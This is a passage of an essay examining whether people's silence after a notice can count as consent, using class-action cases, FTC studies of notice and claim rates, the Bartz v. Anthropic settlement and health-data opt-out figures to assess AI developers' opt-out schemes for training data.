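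In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a state court can bind absent plaintiffs in a suit for money without requiring them to opt in, provided they can opt out by returning a form. They must also get the best practicable notice, describing the case and their rights in it, and have an opportunity to take part, in person or through a lawyer. The named plaintiffs must adequately represent them throughout, sharing their interests and having no conflict with them.

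The Court gave two main reasons for not requiring an opt-in. First, an absent plaintiff has much less to fear than a defendant. A defendant who ignores a lawsuit may have to pay damages, while an absent plaintiff doesn't have to hire a lawyer or travel, and at worst usually loses a claim. Second, people with small claims often wouldn't bother to join, and might never otherwise learn of their rights, so an opt-in could make many suits too small to be worth bringing. Anyone with a large claim would probably already have a lawyer and could return the opt-out form. The Court cited the 3,400 people who left as evidence that the right to opt out was more than a formality.

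These are good reasons, but they assume that the absent people would benefit from being included. An owner who threw the letter away stayed in a lawsuit that might pay them $100, a chance they would have lost if they had needed to opt in. A user who overlooks an email about opting out of AI training stays in an arrangement that mainly benefits the company, which gets free training material.

Kansas also didn't treat people as willing members of the class when it knew their notice letters hadn't been delivered. A developer that followed this example would leave out the posts of every user whose email bounced.

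It is less clear whether the remaining owners had consented. The Court framed the question as one of how stringent "the requirement for a showing of consent" should be, and suggested that one could usually presume consent from an unreturned form. *Do Mandatory Monetary Settlement Classes Violate Due Process?* says the Court reasoned that people who didn't opt out "effectively consented" to the Kansas court's authority.

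But the U.S. Supreme Court would not let Kansas take the idea any further. The Kansas judges had also applied their own state's law to every claim, remarking that the owners had indicated a desire for it. Kansas law allowed more interest than the law of Texas or Oklahoma, so many owners may have welcomed it. The Supreme Court gave "little credence" to the argument that they had asked for Kansas law by failing to opt out, and added that even a real wish for it would rarely settle which law applied. An owner's silence was enough to keep them in the case, but it didn't count as agreement to whatever else the Kansas court did with their claim. A company that treats continued use of its website as acceptance of every later change to its terms is inferring far more from silence than the Supreme Court did.

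### What the notice must explain, and how many people must get it

Under Rule 23, a notice in a suit for money must explain that members can leave by a certain date and that the judgment will bind everyone who doesn't. Since 2003 the rule has also required plain language. Anyone who reads such a notice should therefore know how to object, how long they have, and what will happen if they do nothing. That is most of what Simmons thinks people must know before their silence can be consent, but the notice informs only those who read it.

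Under the 2018 amendments to Rule 23, a judge considers a proposed class action settlement twice. According to the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices Implementing 2018 Amendments to Rule 23 Class Action*, the court first decides whether to send the class notice of the settlement, and later holds a hearing and decides whether to approve it. The judge may stop a weak proposal before any notice goes out, and can reject a settlement even if hardly anyone has objected to it.

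Judicature's *Guidance on New Rule 23 Class Action Settlement Provisions* lists other changes, including electronic notice and limits on paying people who object. The limits on payment matter to Jackson's argument in the trust fund case because an objector can protect people who never heard about a settlement only if the parties can't pay that person to drop the objection.

Rule 23 gives no figure for how many people a notice must reach. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, advises in its *Judges' Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010) that a notice campaign can often reasonably reach between 70% and 95% of a class. In a study of published decisions, the median reach of court-approved plans was 87%.

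Reach here means the share of the class to whom a notice was delivered or shown, whether or not they read it. In a class of ten million, a plan with a reach of 87% would miss 1.3 million people, and the judgment would normally bind them too.

Under the checklist, planners measuring reach shouldn't add up the circulation of several newspapers, because some people read more than one, and they shouldn't count news stories that might or might not appear. The Federal Judicial Center is also wary of internet advertising, where inflated audience figures are common, and advises judges to get unbiased evidence in case the firm that designed the campaign did inadequate work. People should have at least 30 days to act after the notices have gone out, and preferably 60 to 90. The social network's email in the earlier example gave them the minimum.

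Under the same guidance, an opt-out class "may not be appropriate" if it would cost too much to inform a high percentage of its members. If a well-written notice would still leave people unsure whether they belong to the class, the judge should consider whether the class definition is wrong. AI developers tend to face both problems, since few people know whether a particular training set contains something they wrote. Under the guidance, difficulty in reaching people is a reason to doubt that an opt-out is suitable at all, though a developer may cite it as a reason for going ahead with a public announcement.

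Still, the range of 70% to 95% doesn't carry much moral weight, because it describes what notice campaigns can usually achieve. Nobody derived it from a view about how many people may fairly lose their rights without knowing. The Federal Judicial Center's *Illustrative Forms of Class-Action Notices* acknowledges help with the checklist from Todd Hilsee, a class-notice consultant. His experience presumably made the advice more practical, but his business is notice campaigns.

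### Asbestos and people who weren't ill yet

Diseases caused by asbestos can take as long as 40 years to appear. In the early 1990s, as large numbers of claims reached the courts, 20 former manufacturers tried to settle with people who had not yet sued. The proposed terms covered anyone exposed to the companies' products through their own work or the work of someone they lived with, along with these people's families. The class may have had millions of members. Neither side intended to go to trial, and they filed the complaint, the reply and the settlement on the same day in January 1993.

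The settlement offered most victims of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, between $20,000 and $200,000, with no adjustment for inflation. People who were still healthy got nothing unless they later fell ill. Members had three months to opt out. After that, only a few each year could take their claims to court. The companies could withdraw after ten years.

One objector's husband, Casimir Balonis, had been exposed to asbestos in the late 1940s. By her account, he learned that he had mesothelioma in May 1994, after the three-month period for opting out of the class had ended. The choice hadn't mattered to him before the diagnosis. The couple sued some of the companies in Maryland and faced a charge of contempt for defying a federal order against separate suits. He died in October 1996.

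In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the class. It noted that many members might not know they had been exposed to asbestos, and that those who did know might lack the information or foresight to decide sensibly whether to opt out. The class also included future spouses and children, whom nobody could notify. The Court did not decide whether the notice was adequate, but it recognised "the gravity of the question" whether notice could ever suffice for "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous".

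A large share of the people AI affects are in this position. Someone who may lose a job to an AI system in eight years, or whose child will one day learn from one, doesn't know what they would be agreeing to. Better advertising would help only a little, because the information they need doesn't exist yet.

The Court found other faults, so it didn't have to settle the question of notice. The members' circumstances differed too much for a single case, and their representatives had conflicting interests. Each of the nine lead plaintiffs represented the entire class, though some were already ill and others were not. The sick needed generous payments immediately, while the healthy needed a fund that would keep up with inflation and still have money in it decades later. The Court found "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for these groups, and the companies' ability to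 afford the payments did not solve the problem.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on another possible conflict. The lawyers who negotiated for the class also had thousands of clients with existing claims. The companies had told these lawyers that they would resist settling those claims without some protection against future ones. In one of the separate agreements that followed, the companies promised the existing clients more than $200 million.

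The trial court had found the terms fair, and the companies argued that all class members shared an interest in a fair settlement. The Supreme Court replied that fairness can't replace the other safeguards. Lawyers who can't threaten to go to trial have little to bargain with. A judge who hears only from people who want the deal may also not learn what is wrong with it. Justices Breyer and Stevens disagreed in part and would have sent the case back to the appeals court.

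An AI company that consults the public has a similar problem with representation. A panel of enthusiastic users may give excellent advice about what users want, but it can't represent translators who expect to lose work to the product. Adding a few translators doesn't fully solve this if the panel then has to agree on a single position. In the asbestos case, the Court thought that groups with opposing interests each needed representatives who acted only for that group.

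### A licence to sell books

Google began copying library books in 2004 and had scanned more than 12 million by 2011. Millions of these were still in copyright, and Google had not asked permission. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 over the scanning and over the short "snippets" that Google displayed in search results. The two sides then negotiated a settlement under which Google would pay at least $45 million for past copying and could sell access to whole books that were out of print. Rights holders would receive 63% of the revenue and could withdraw their books at any time, but if they did nothing, Google could go ahead with the sales.

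The notice campaign in *The Authors Guild v. Google Inc* was far better than those in the earlier cases. The parties sent more than 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages, and the case was widely reported. Chin (2011) was satisfied with the notice but refused to approve the settlement.

The settlement dealt partly with what Google had already done, which a class action can properly settle. It also licensed what Google would do next, including selling complete books, though nobody had sued over that because Google wasn't doing it. Judge Chin rejected the settlement mainly because he held that this second part went beyond what Rule 23 allows. *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) describes this as the "clear and direct" holding of a 48-page decision that leaves much else unsettled.

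The plaintiffs pointed out that many people ignore every class action and lose their claims anyway, so there was nothing unusual about authors who never came forward. Chin answered that people in other class actions give up claims for past wrongs, whereas this settlement would treat authors' silence as a licence for future use of their work. They would lose rights by doing nothing, which copyright normally doesn't allow. One objector's grandfather had published his own memoir in 1988 and died in the 1990s. Google would probably have classed the book as an orphan, meaning one whose owner it couldn't find, although the family knew that his three daughters owned it.

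Chin also saw conflicts of interest. Many academic authors wanted their books freely available, while the organisations that had negotiated for them wanted to maximise profits. Neither side had much incentive to track down missing owners, because Google could sell more unclaimed books if fewer people opted out.

About 6,800 people opted out, which Chin called "an extremely high number". The plaintiffs put the class at hundreds of thousands or even millions, so a much smaller proportion opted out than in the Kansas case. Chin also considered what objectors had written, and suggested that changing the settlement to an opt-in would answer many of their concerns.

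The law isn't completely settled. Chin cited a 2002 decision in which another appeals court had approved a class settlement that included a future business arrangement. Google also later won the underlying case, when the courts held that its scanning and snippets were fair use, which requires no permission. So a company may sometimes be entitled to use people's work without asking them. But when Google did need permission, it couldn't treat authors' silence as consent.

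For AI developers, the most useful part of the decision is probably its distinction between past and future conduct. Authors can settle a claim over books a company has already copied, as they did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, without licensing it to copy more. When a company announces that it will train on everything its users post from now on, the announcement resembles the part of the Google settlement that Chin rejected, and no judge reviews it. Users can usually change their minds later, but Chin rejected the Google settlement even though authors could do the same.

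### A tax rise in Denver

Governments make rules that affect millions of people without notifying each of them. Early in the twentieth century, Colorado's tax authorities ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. One owner, the Bi-Metallic Investment Company, sued because it had been given no hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Bi-Metallic Co. v. Colorado*. Holmes (1915), writing for the Court, reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it isn't practical for each of them to have a direct say.

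He distinguished an earlier case in which Denver had charged a few owners for paving a street and based each charge on the particular property. Those owners were entitled to a hearing. The order in the Bi-Metallic case treated everyone's property alike, so an individual owner could tell the authorities little that the others couldn't.

A company choosing the default values of an AI model could make part of this argument, since its decision is also general and it can't hold a hearing for everyone who might talk to the model or read something it wrote. But Holmes didn't think impracticality was enough on its own. He held that people affected by general rules are protected by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make them. Denver's residents could vote, but nobody outside a company votes for its directors. Customers can take their money elsewhere, but people who aren't customers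 don't have even that power.

A defender of the company could reply that voters do have remote power over it, because they elect the legislators who can regulate it. If a legislature has examined a practice and decided to allow it, the company can reasonably point to that decision. But it would then be relying on the legislature, and its own announcement would add little. The argument is much weaker where legislators haven't considered the matter, and weaker still for people in other countries, who may use a model every day but can't vote where its developer is based.

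Even when public bodies make the rules, the power to vote has come to seem like weak protection, and US law now requires federal agencies to invite public comments on many rules before adopting them. A company that wants to use Holmes's argument would have to give the people affected some real power over its rules, or answer to an outside body that could overturn those rules. Otherwise it can argue only that asking everyone was impractical, which gives no one a reason to accept the result.

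### When a notice binds

Taken together, these cases allow a notice to bind people who stay silent in a suit for money under roughly these conditions:

- A court supervises the process and can reject the outcome even if few people object.
- Everyone whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort gets an individual notice, and they use advertisements only for the rest.
- The notice explains in plain language what is at stake, what silence will mean, and how and when to respond.
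- People have time to object or take part, and can leave by returning a simple form.
- Their representatives share their interests, and groups whose interests conflict have separate representatives.
- The result settles the dispute that brought the parties to court and doesn't give the defendant a broad licence for the future.

When a court enters a judgment on these terms, it ends claims, including those of people who never knew they had them. Someone whose letter went missing without the court finding out loses the right to sue, just like someone who read the letter and decided to stay in the case. Since the first person agreed to nothing, the court's authority and the safeguards around it bind them both, not their consent.

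## How many people see, understand and act on a notice

A judge reviewing a class action notice can usually find out how many letters and emails were sent, how many were returned undelivered and how many people replied. Records of how many people saw and understood the notice are much worse. This matters because, on Simmons's conditions, silence is consent only if people knew they were being asked to consent.

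Most of the evidence comes from American consumer class actions over things like overdraft fees and misleading advertising. People who get a notice in these cases can usually apply for money, and the claim rate is the share who do. This is a fairly generous test of a notice, since anyone who reads it has something to gain by responding.

### A hundred million notices

*Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) reports two studies by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. For one study, the FTC ordered seven of the largest firms that administer settlements to provide data on their biggest consumer cases, mostly from 2013 to 2015. Staff were able to use data from 149 settlements.

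The firms had sent about 105 million notices, of which 14 million, or 13%, were undeliverable. Returned letters and bounced emails leave a record, so delivery is easy to measure. But the measure is crude, because an email that goes to a spam folder normally counts as delivered.

The firms had figures on opening for only ten of the email campaigns. In these, recipients opened 14% of the emails sent, or 17% of those delivered. The average leaves out one very large settlement with an opening rate about five times as high, so it may understate how often people opened the emails. In the four campaigns that also had data on clicks, recipients followed a link in 4% of the emails sent, or a fifth of those opened.

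But in those four campaigns the claim rate averaged 20%, far above the share of emails that led to a click. Many claimants presumably found the form another way, perhaps through a letter or an advertisement. A company that counted only clicks could therefore underestimate how many people its notice had reached.

### Who claimed

Staff could calculate a meaningful claim rate for 116 settlements. The median was 9%. The mean weighted by the number of people notified was lower, at 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest claim rates. In the bottom tenth of settlements at most 2% of people claimed, while in the top tenth at least 34% did.

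Results also differed by how the notice was sent. A packet here is a letter with a detailed notice, usually including a claim form.

| Main type of notice | Undeliverable | Median claim rate | Weighted mean claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Postcard | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Email | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Email, which an AI developer would normally use to contact its account holders, had the lowest rate. The FTC warns against concluding that paper caused the higher rates, because a company that has its customers' postal addresses may also know those customers better. The difference between packets and email remained after a statistical comparison controlled for several other features of the settlements, but the difference between packets and postcards did not.

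In the same comparison, settlements that contacted people at least twice had claim rates almost 6 percentage points higher than those that tried once. Rates were about 10 points higher when notices prominently used ordinary words for the payment, such as "refund" or "cash". Postcards with a tear-off claim form had about twice the claim rate of those without one, though that figure comes from only 22 settlements.

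People were about as likely to claim a small payment as a large one. The weighted claim rate was 6% where the typical payment was under $10 and 7% where it was over $200. About a third of the notices didn't estimate the payment, and staff suggest that many people never read far enough to learn what they could get.

Only 0.01% of the people notified asked to leave the settlement, and 0.0003% (three in a million) objected to it. So by the weighted average, about 96% of people didn't claim, leave or object.

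The rates at which people cash settlement cheques suggest that these people did care. In some settlements that pay everyone automatically, with no claim form, recipients cashed 55% of the cheques. Even when the typical payment was under $10, they cashed 39%. The FTC's refund programme shows a similar gap. When the agency has a customer list and posts the cheques, about two thirds of people cash them, but when people have to apply, only 5% to 20% do.

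Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* concludes that people want their money but the paperwork puts them off. The consumer group relies on the high rate of cheque cashing, which was 77% in settlements that required a claim. That figure alone proves little, because anyone who has filled in a form to get a cheque will probably cash it. The automatic payments are better evidence, because those recipients hadn't asked for anything. The settlements that paid automatically may have differed in other ways, but a gap between 55% and 4% is hard to explain by indifference.

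### An inbox with ten emails

For its other study, in January 2018, the FTC had a research firm show 8,000 people a picture of an inbox containing ten emails. One was about a class action against an invented company, Sonoro Technologies, and the rest were about things like promotions and orders. Participants picked the emails they would be likely to open and judged what the class action email was about. They then saw its full text and answered questions about how to get a $100 refund. The researchers randomly varied the email's sender, subject line and layout, and whether it displayed a court seal.

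Overall, 38% said they would open the email, more than twice the 14% of emails that recipients opened in the ten real campaigns. The FTC advises against applying the survey percentages to the general public, because the respondents were volunteers looking at a static image, and people taking a survey are already paying attention to the emails they are shown. The comparisons between versions of the email are more reliable.

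Subject lines that attracted more people were understood by fewer. With "Notice of Refund", just over half of participants said they would open the email, but only 40% understood what it was. When the subject line named the lawsuit, 48% understood what the email was, but only 27% said they would open it. Adding the words "$100 refund available" reduced comprehension from 44% to 32%, mainly because more people took the email for an advertisement. "Spam" was the most common word in the explanations of people who wouldn't open the email.

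Even after seeing the whole email, only 49% correctly identified what it was, and 41% knew what to do next. The second measure is a little strict. About four in five realised they had to fill in a claim form, but many also accepted at least one wrong answer, such as complaining to the company or hiring a lawyer. Somebody who filed both a claim and a complaint would still have got the refund. The quarter who thought the money would come automatically made a more serious mistake, because people who believe that have no reason to respond.

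The researchers also compared a traditional, text-heavy email with two shorter versions. Of the people shown the long email, 57% correctly identified what it was, compared with 46% and 44% for the shorter ones. The shortest version was best at explaining what to do, but people who saw either short version were more likely to call it "spam" or a "scam". Manson and O'Neill may be right that a request for consent can leave out most of the detail, but a short email also has to convince people that it is genuine. The court seal raised comprehension by only 3 points.

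None of the questions tested whether people understood that they could leave the settlement, or that they would lose the right to sue if they did nothing. People would need to know both for their silence to count as consent. Only about a fifth of the 98 real notices that staff examined prominently warned of a simpler consequence, that anyone who did nothing would get no money.

### Terms that people had already accepted

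The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had earlier found similar claim rates for settlements over bank accounts, credit cards and other financial products. The average rate in its *Arbitration Study* (2015) depends heavily on how it is calculated. Across 105 settlements, the median was 8%, and the plain average, which treats all settlements equally, was 21%. The weighted mean was 4%, but it would have been 11% without one case that had 190 million members.

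The CFPB also surveyed 1,007 credit card holders about arbitration clauses, which let either side insist on taking a dispute to a private arbitrator and nearly always rule out class actions. More than 75% didn't know whether their contracts had such a clause, and fewer than 7% of those covered by one realised that it restricted their right to sue in court. Most of those covered wrongly thought they could join a class action. Some card companies had let customers opt out of the clause, but customers were generally unaware of that too.

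The survey measured what people knew, not what they had read. Some may have read the clause years earlier and forgotten it. Others had sensible reasons not to read it, since cardholders said that dispute rules played little or no part in their choice of card and that they rarely considered legal action, even over a fee they knew was wrong. But they had all accepted a written contract, which is more than a user does by ignoring an email. If so few of them knew about a term that limited their right to go to court, a company can't assume that its users know about a paragraph on AI training just because they have an account.

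### Half a million books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a counterexample. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement over books it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. Most of the figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

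The settlement covers 482,460 works, all named on a published list. The administrator collected contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organisations, the US Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent letters and emails to 594,945 people and companies who might own rights to the works. It then sent reminders, placed press notices and ran a social media campaign. For 99.5% of the works, at least one notice was sent and was not returned as undeliverable.

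The judge relied on that figure, but it counts works rather than recipients. Notices reached 506,194 of the 594,945 intended recipients, or about 85%. That is well within the range the Federal Judicial Center considers reasonable and about the same as in the FTC's consumer settlements. The figure for works is higher, presumably because a book often has more than one possible owner, such as an author and a publisher, and one successful delivery is enough for the book to count.

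By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, a much higher share than in the consumer cases. The award is about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, split if the work has more than one owner. The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, roughly a third of what they first requested. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) that class counsel expected to pay about $2,200 a work at first and the rest after Anthropic's final payment. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later listed the first payments for the week of November 23.

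The administrator received only 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 works, or 0.37% of the list. That is about 0.07% of the owners whose notices got through, but still several times the average opt-out rate in the FTC's sample. Owners who opted out had about five works each on average, which fits the Supreme Court's expectation in the Kansas royalties case that people with larger claims are the ones who will opt out.

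The late requests to opt out of the settlement show how differently a notice can reach people. Esquivel and Castells, an aunt and nephew who had written a book together, missed the deadline of February 9, 2026. He said he had never received a notice. She lives in Mexico, speaks Spanish and couldn't understand the notice. She learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, and then had a stroke. The judge let both opt out but refused the other late requests, including one from Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer. The administrator had mailed him three notices, and none was returned. He had asked his publisher about the settlement in April but didn't try to opt out until the end of June.

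### Why the result was so different

The claim rate was as high as 91.3% partly because the court counted works rather than people. A publisher that claims for a thousand titles adds a thousand to the total, and an author who does nothing can still have a book counted because somebody else claimed for it. Nobody has published the share of people who claimed, which could be a good deal lower. Even so, owners left fewer than one work in ten unclaimed, so a real difference from the consumer cases probably remains.

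The larger payment is the most natural explanation. The typical payment in the FTC's settlements was $69, and few people would ignore the $3,000 offered in *Bartz*. But this is an inference, and the FTC's data offer it little support, since larger payments didn't go with higher claim rates. The data don't rule it out either, because only about a tenth of those settlements typically paid $500 or more, and *Bartz* is far outside the range that staff could study.

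The list of works may also have helped. An author could look up a title on the settlement website to see whether it was covered, without remembering a purchase or searching for a receipt. This is also an inference. In the FTC's sample, notices stating that the company's records showed the recipient was affected had about the same claim rates as vaguer ones, though such a statement is less convincing than finding one's own book on a list.

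The evidence for direct contact and reminders is better. The *Bartz* administrator used both, and the consumer settlements that contacted people more than once had clearly higher claim rates than those that didn't. Delivery alone can't explain the difference, because a similar share of notices were delivered in both groups.

Organised intermediaries probably mattered most, though no study has separated their effect from that of other factors. Publishers and writers' groups supplied contact details, and the Authors Guild (2026) takes some credit in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* for making sure that authors learned of their rights. Publishers probably filed many of the claims themselves, and authors probably heard about the case from people they trusted, which would have eased the suspicion that made so many emails fail in the FTC's experiment.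 Bank customers charged an unfair fee have no such group to tell them that an email is real, and nor do most people whose blog posts and photographs end up in training data.

### The people who weren't asked

The settlement covers only books that are on the list, have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and were registered by their owners with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. The court kept to these requirements because registration gives owners access to fixed damages and the records make ownership easier to establish. But many authors never register their books, particularly outside the United States, and several Italian publishers were among those who objected.

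The judge struck out the objections from people outside the class, who have no standing to object to its settlement, and overruled the requests to add more works. These outsiders had raised the most substantial objections, according to the Authors Alliance in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*. The rule is less unfair than it sounds, because they have given nothing up and can still sue Anthropic themselves. But the figures for claims, opt-outs and objections cover only people whose paperwork qualified them for the class, so they don't show how other authors feel.

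The class members also did not license anything for the future. They gave up claims over the downloading and copying of the listed books before August 25, 2025, but kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and what the company does later. This is the main difference from the Google settlement that Judge Chin rejected. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and has told the court that none of its commercially released language models were trained on them.

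### What a claim rate is evidence of

Judge Martínez-Olguín described the class's response as "overwhelmingly favorable", citing the high claim rate and the small number of opt-outs and objections. This is a normal way for a court to assess a settlement, and some class members wrote to support this one, but the claim rate is weak evidence of what authors think.

Once the opt-out deadline had passed, an author who hated the settlement had as much reason to file a claim as one who loved it. Owners had to opt out by February 9 but could file claims until March 30, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). During those seven weeks, authors still in the class were going to lose the right to sue over the listed books whatever they thought of the deal. Filing a claim took a little time and could bring in thousands of dollars.

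An unhappy author could leave the settlement before February 9, but would then have to sue Anthropic separately or get nothing. Several objectors wanted things that weren't available on the claim form, such as credit in the output of AI models, a licensing scheme or the deletion of models. An author could take the money and still object to what the company did. Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, said he was proud of what the group had done but hesitated to call the result an all-out win, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026).

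The absence of appeals is equally weak evidence of approval. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) notes that no class member or objector appealed in time, and that the only two appeals came from lawyers left out of the fee award. Appeals are expensive, and those lawyers had far more money at stake than any author with one or two books.

A high claim rate does help a court judge whether a notice campaign worked, because it shows that somebody connected with most of the works knew about the settlement and thought the money was worth filling out a form for. It also makes silence a little easier to interpret. If most owners of a certain kind of book have responded, the others were at least fairly likely to have heard about the settlement. But the owners of some 42,000 works hadn't claimed by mid-April, and they may include people who had died, people who never got the letter and people who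 refused on principle to take Anthropic's money.

A low claim rate is even harder to interpret, because ignorance, distrust and a trivial sum all produce it. In the FTC's real email campaigns, most people never opened the message, which suggests ignorance. In the experiment, many people saw the notice and thought it was a scam. Others may understand the notice and still decide that $8 isn't worth ten minutes. Only these last people have made anything like the choice a company would want to infer from silence, and we can't tell from the claim rate how many of them there are.

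A company could telephone a few hundred randomly chosen people who hadn't responded to a notice and ask whether they had seen it, what they thought would happen if they ignored it, and what they would have preferred. The FTC recommends sending different versions of a notice to random groups and comparing the results, as technology companies routinely do with advertisements. A developer with millions of email addresses could do both before its deadline. If most people hadn't understood the notice, the developer could rewrite it and give them longer to answer.

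## What low opt-out rates show

The opt-out rate is the share of people included by default who act to leave. It depends on how many people object and on how many of those objectors hear of the plan, find the form and fill it in. A company can know the rate without contacting anyone, and it is usually low, but a low rate doesn't show that everyone else agreed.

### Twelve people in eighty-seven thousand

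Few members of American class actions leave even when they can, as Betson and Tidmarsh (2012) observe. In the FTC's sample of settlements, the median number of people sent notices was about 87,000, and the median number who asked to leave was 12. In at least half of the settlements with data on objections, nobody objected. Lack of time doesn't explain this, since the median notice period was 90 days.

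The main table in the FTC's report gives average rates of 0.01% for leaving and 0.0003% for objecting. A sentence in the body of the report reverses them, and so does Ballard Spahr's *FTC Study* (2019), a law firm's summary. The counts show that the table is right, because 12 people leaving out of 87,000 is about 0.01%.

People opt out more often when they have more to gain from it. In a 2004 Vanderbilt Law Review study, Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found the highest opt-out rates in mass tort cases, where many members have injuries serious enough to sue over alone. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, found something similar in shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2018. Of the settlements worth $500 million or more, 65% had at least one investor opt out, compared with fewer than 4% of smaller ones. These figures count settlements rather than people, and huge settlements probably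 have more members, which could explain part of the gap. Earlier research had found that pension funds, which can afford lawyers, were the most common plaintiffs among those who opted out.

Like the authors in *Bartz*, consumers who opt out must sue alone or get nothing. Hardly anyone would sue over a typical payment of $69, so the low opt-out rate is almost no evidence that people like the deal.

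Opt-outs from data sharing are a better test, because people who leave don't usually have to give up any money.

### England in June 2021

Patients in England can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for research and planning. The NHS introduced this national data opt-out in 2018, after public distrust led to the end of care.data, an earlier plan for a national database. Patients can opt out through an app or a website, or by phone, email or post, and doing so doesn't affect their own treatment.

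On 12 May 2021 the government launched a plan to collect the records held by family doctors (GPs) in one central database, with patients' identities replaced by codes. The first deadline for opting out was 23 June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) report in *NHS national data opt-outs* that 2.77% of the 60.8 million patients registered with a GP had opted out by the end of May, and 4.97% by the end of June. About 1.34 million people opted out in that month, compared with 1.68 million in all the time before.

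The default was the same in June as in May, but by June campaigners were urging people to opt out and a deadline was approaching. Kelly, in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, cites a report in *The Observer* that about 107,000 people had opted out in May, so the monthly number rose roughly twelvefold in June. Anyone who had treated the opt-out rate at the end of May as a measure of opinion would have concluded that 97% of patients were content.

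Some of the people in the surge may have accepted the older uses of their records and objected only to the new database, so the surge doesn't prove that all of them had been unhappy for years. But the plan for the database had been public since 12 May, and most of them didn't opt out until June. For at least a few weeks, the register badly undercounted the people who were going to object.

Opt-out rates also varied widely from place to place. At the end of June 2021 the rate was 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster, two towns in the north of England. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship with how deprived an area was, and stark local differences already existed in 2017, after care.data. It is more likely that more people in Oldham heard about the opt-out, or that somebody made it easy for them to use, than that the gap reflects their views alone. They may distrust the NHS more,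 but it is hard to believe that they object five times as often.

The opt-out rate hardly changed after the summer of 2021. The NHS's *National Data Opt-Out* reports a rate of 5.39% that November and 5.40% three years later. Perhaps nearly everyone who objected had opted out by then, or perhaps the newspapers had lost interest.

The rate has begun to rise slightly again, this time over Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform. In a letter of August 2026, the health minister James Frith reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, roughly 0.1% of England's population, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. Frith compared this with 2021, when, he said, the rate rose from below 1% to above 5%. But in the NHS data that Tazare and colleagues analysed, the rate was already 2.77% before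 the surge. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 44,000 people filed legal objections to the platform in September 2026. These objections are separate from national opt-outs, so the opt-out figures would not include anyone who filed only an objection.

### People who think they have already objected

A May 2026 survey gives another reason to doubt the official count. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 27% of 1,279 UK adults thought they had opted out, while the national opt-out rate at the end of that month was 5.62%. Another 36% didn't know they could opt out.

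The comparison is rough because the survey covered the whole UK and the register covers only England. Some respondents may also have been thinking of something else, such as the separate opt-out for the national disease registry. But if the figures are roughly right, about 23% of the people not on the register believe they are on it, so they are counted as not having objected even though they think they have.

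The campaign group medConfidential (2026) says that 20% of people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have opted out. Several research organisations hope that an awareness campaign will lower the opt-out rate. medConfidential doubts this and suggests that publicity could raise the rate towards 20%, as people discover that they never registered an opt-out.

Opting out doesn't always signal opposition, either. In the same survey, 41% of people who felt comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. (This figure must cover only people who were comfortable without conditions, or the numbers wouldn't add up.) People who said they had opted out were also more likely than average to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42% compared with 35%). Understanding Patient Data concludes that opt-outs "do not neatly track opposition", and suggests that people often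 want control over their data, or worry about misuse, without rejecting research itself.

### Ten per cent of Australia

Australians opted out of My Health Record, a national system of digital health records, at a much higher rate. The opt-out period opened in July 2018, and the government planned to create a record for everyone who didn't opt out. By 9 September about 900,000 people, or 3%, had opted out, according to Healthcare IT News' *One in ten Australians opt out of the My Health Record system*. The government then extended the period after privacy fears and complaints that opting out was difficult. By the time it closed on 31 January 2019, 9.9% of eligible people had opted out (2,517,921 of 25,459,544), according to iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*.

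An official who measured opposition in September would have put it at a third of its January level. The extra time and the continuing row in the press probably both contributed to the difference, but these figures don't show how much each did.

The New Daily (2019) reported that a health department official told senators the result was in line with expectations, because the minister had been looking for 90% participation. A government with a target like that has little reason to make opting out easier.

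By February 2025, 393,000 people had registered for a record after opting out or cancelling one (Australian Digital Health Agency, 2025). Some may have opted out in 2018 to wait and see whether the system was safe. People who had stayed in by oversight already had a record, so they couldn't wait.

### Why people stay where they are put

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults influence people so much. People put off decisions, especially dull ones (inertia). Changing a setting takes time and attention (effort). And people may take the default as advice or as a sign of what most people do (implied recommendation).

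Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this with organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents there were not organ donors by default, and a second group learned that they were. Both groups could confirm or change that status. The third group had no default and had to choose.

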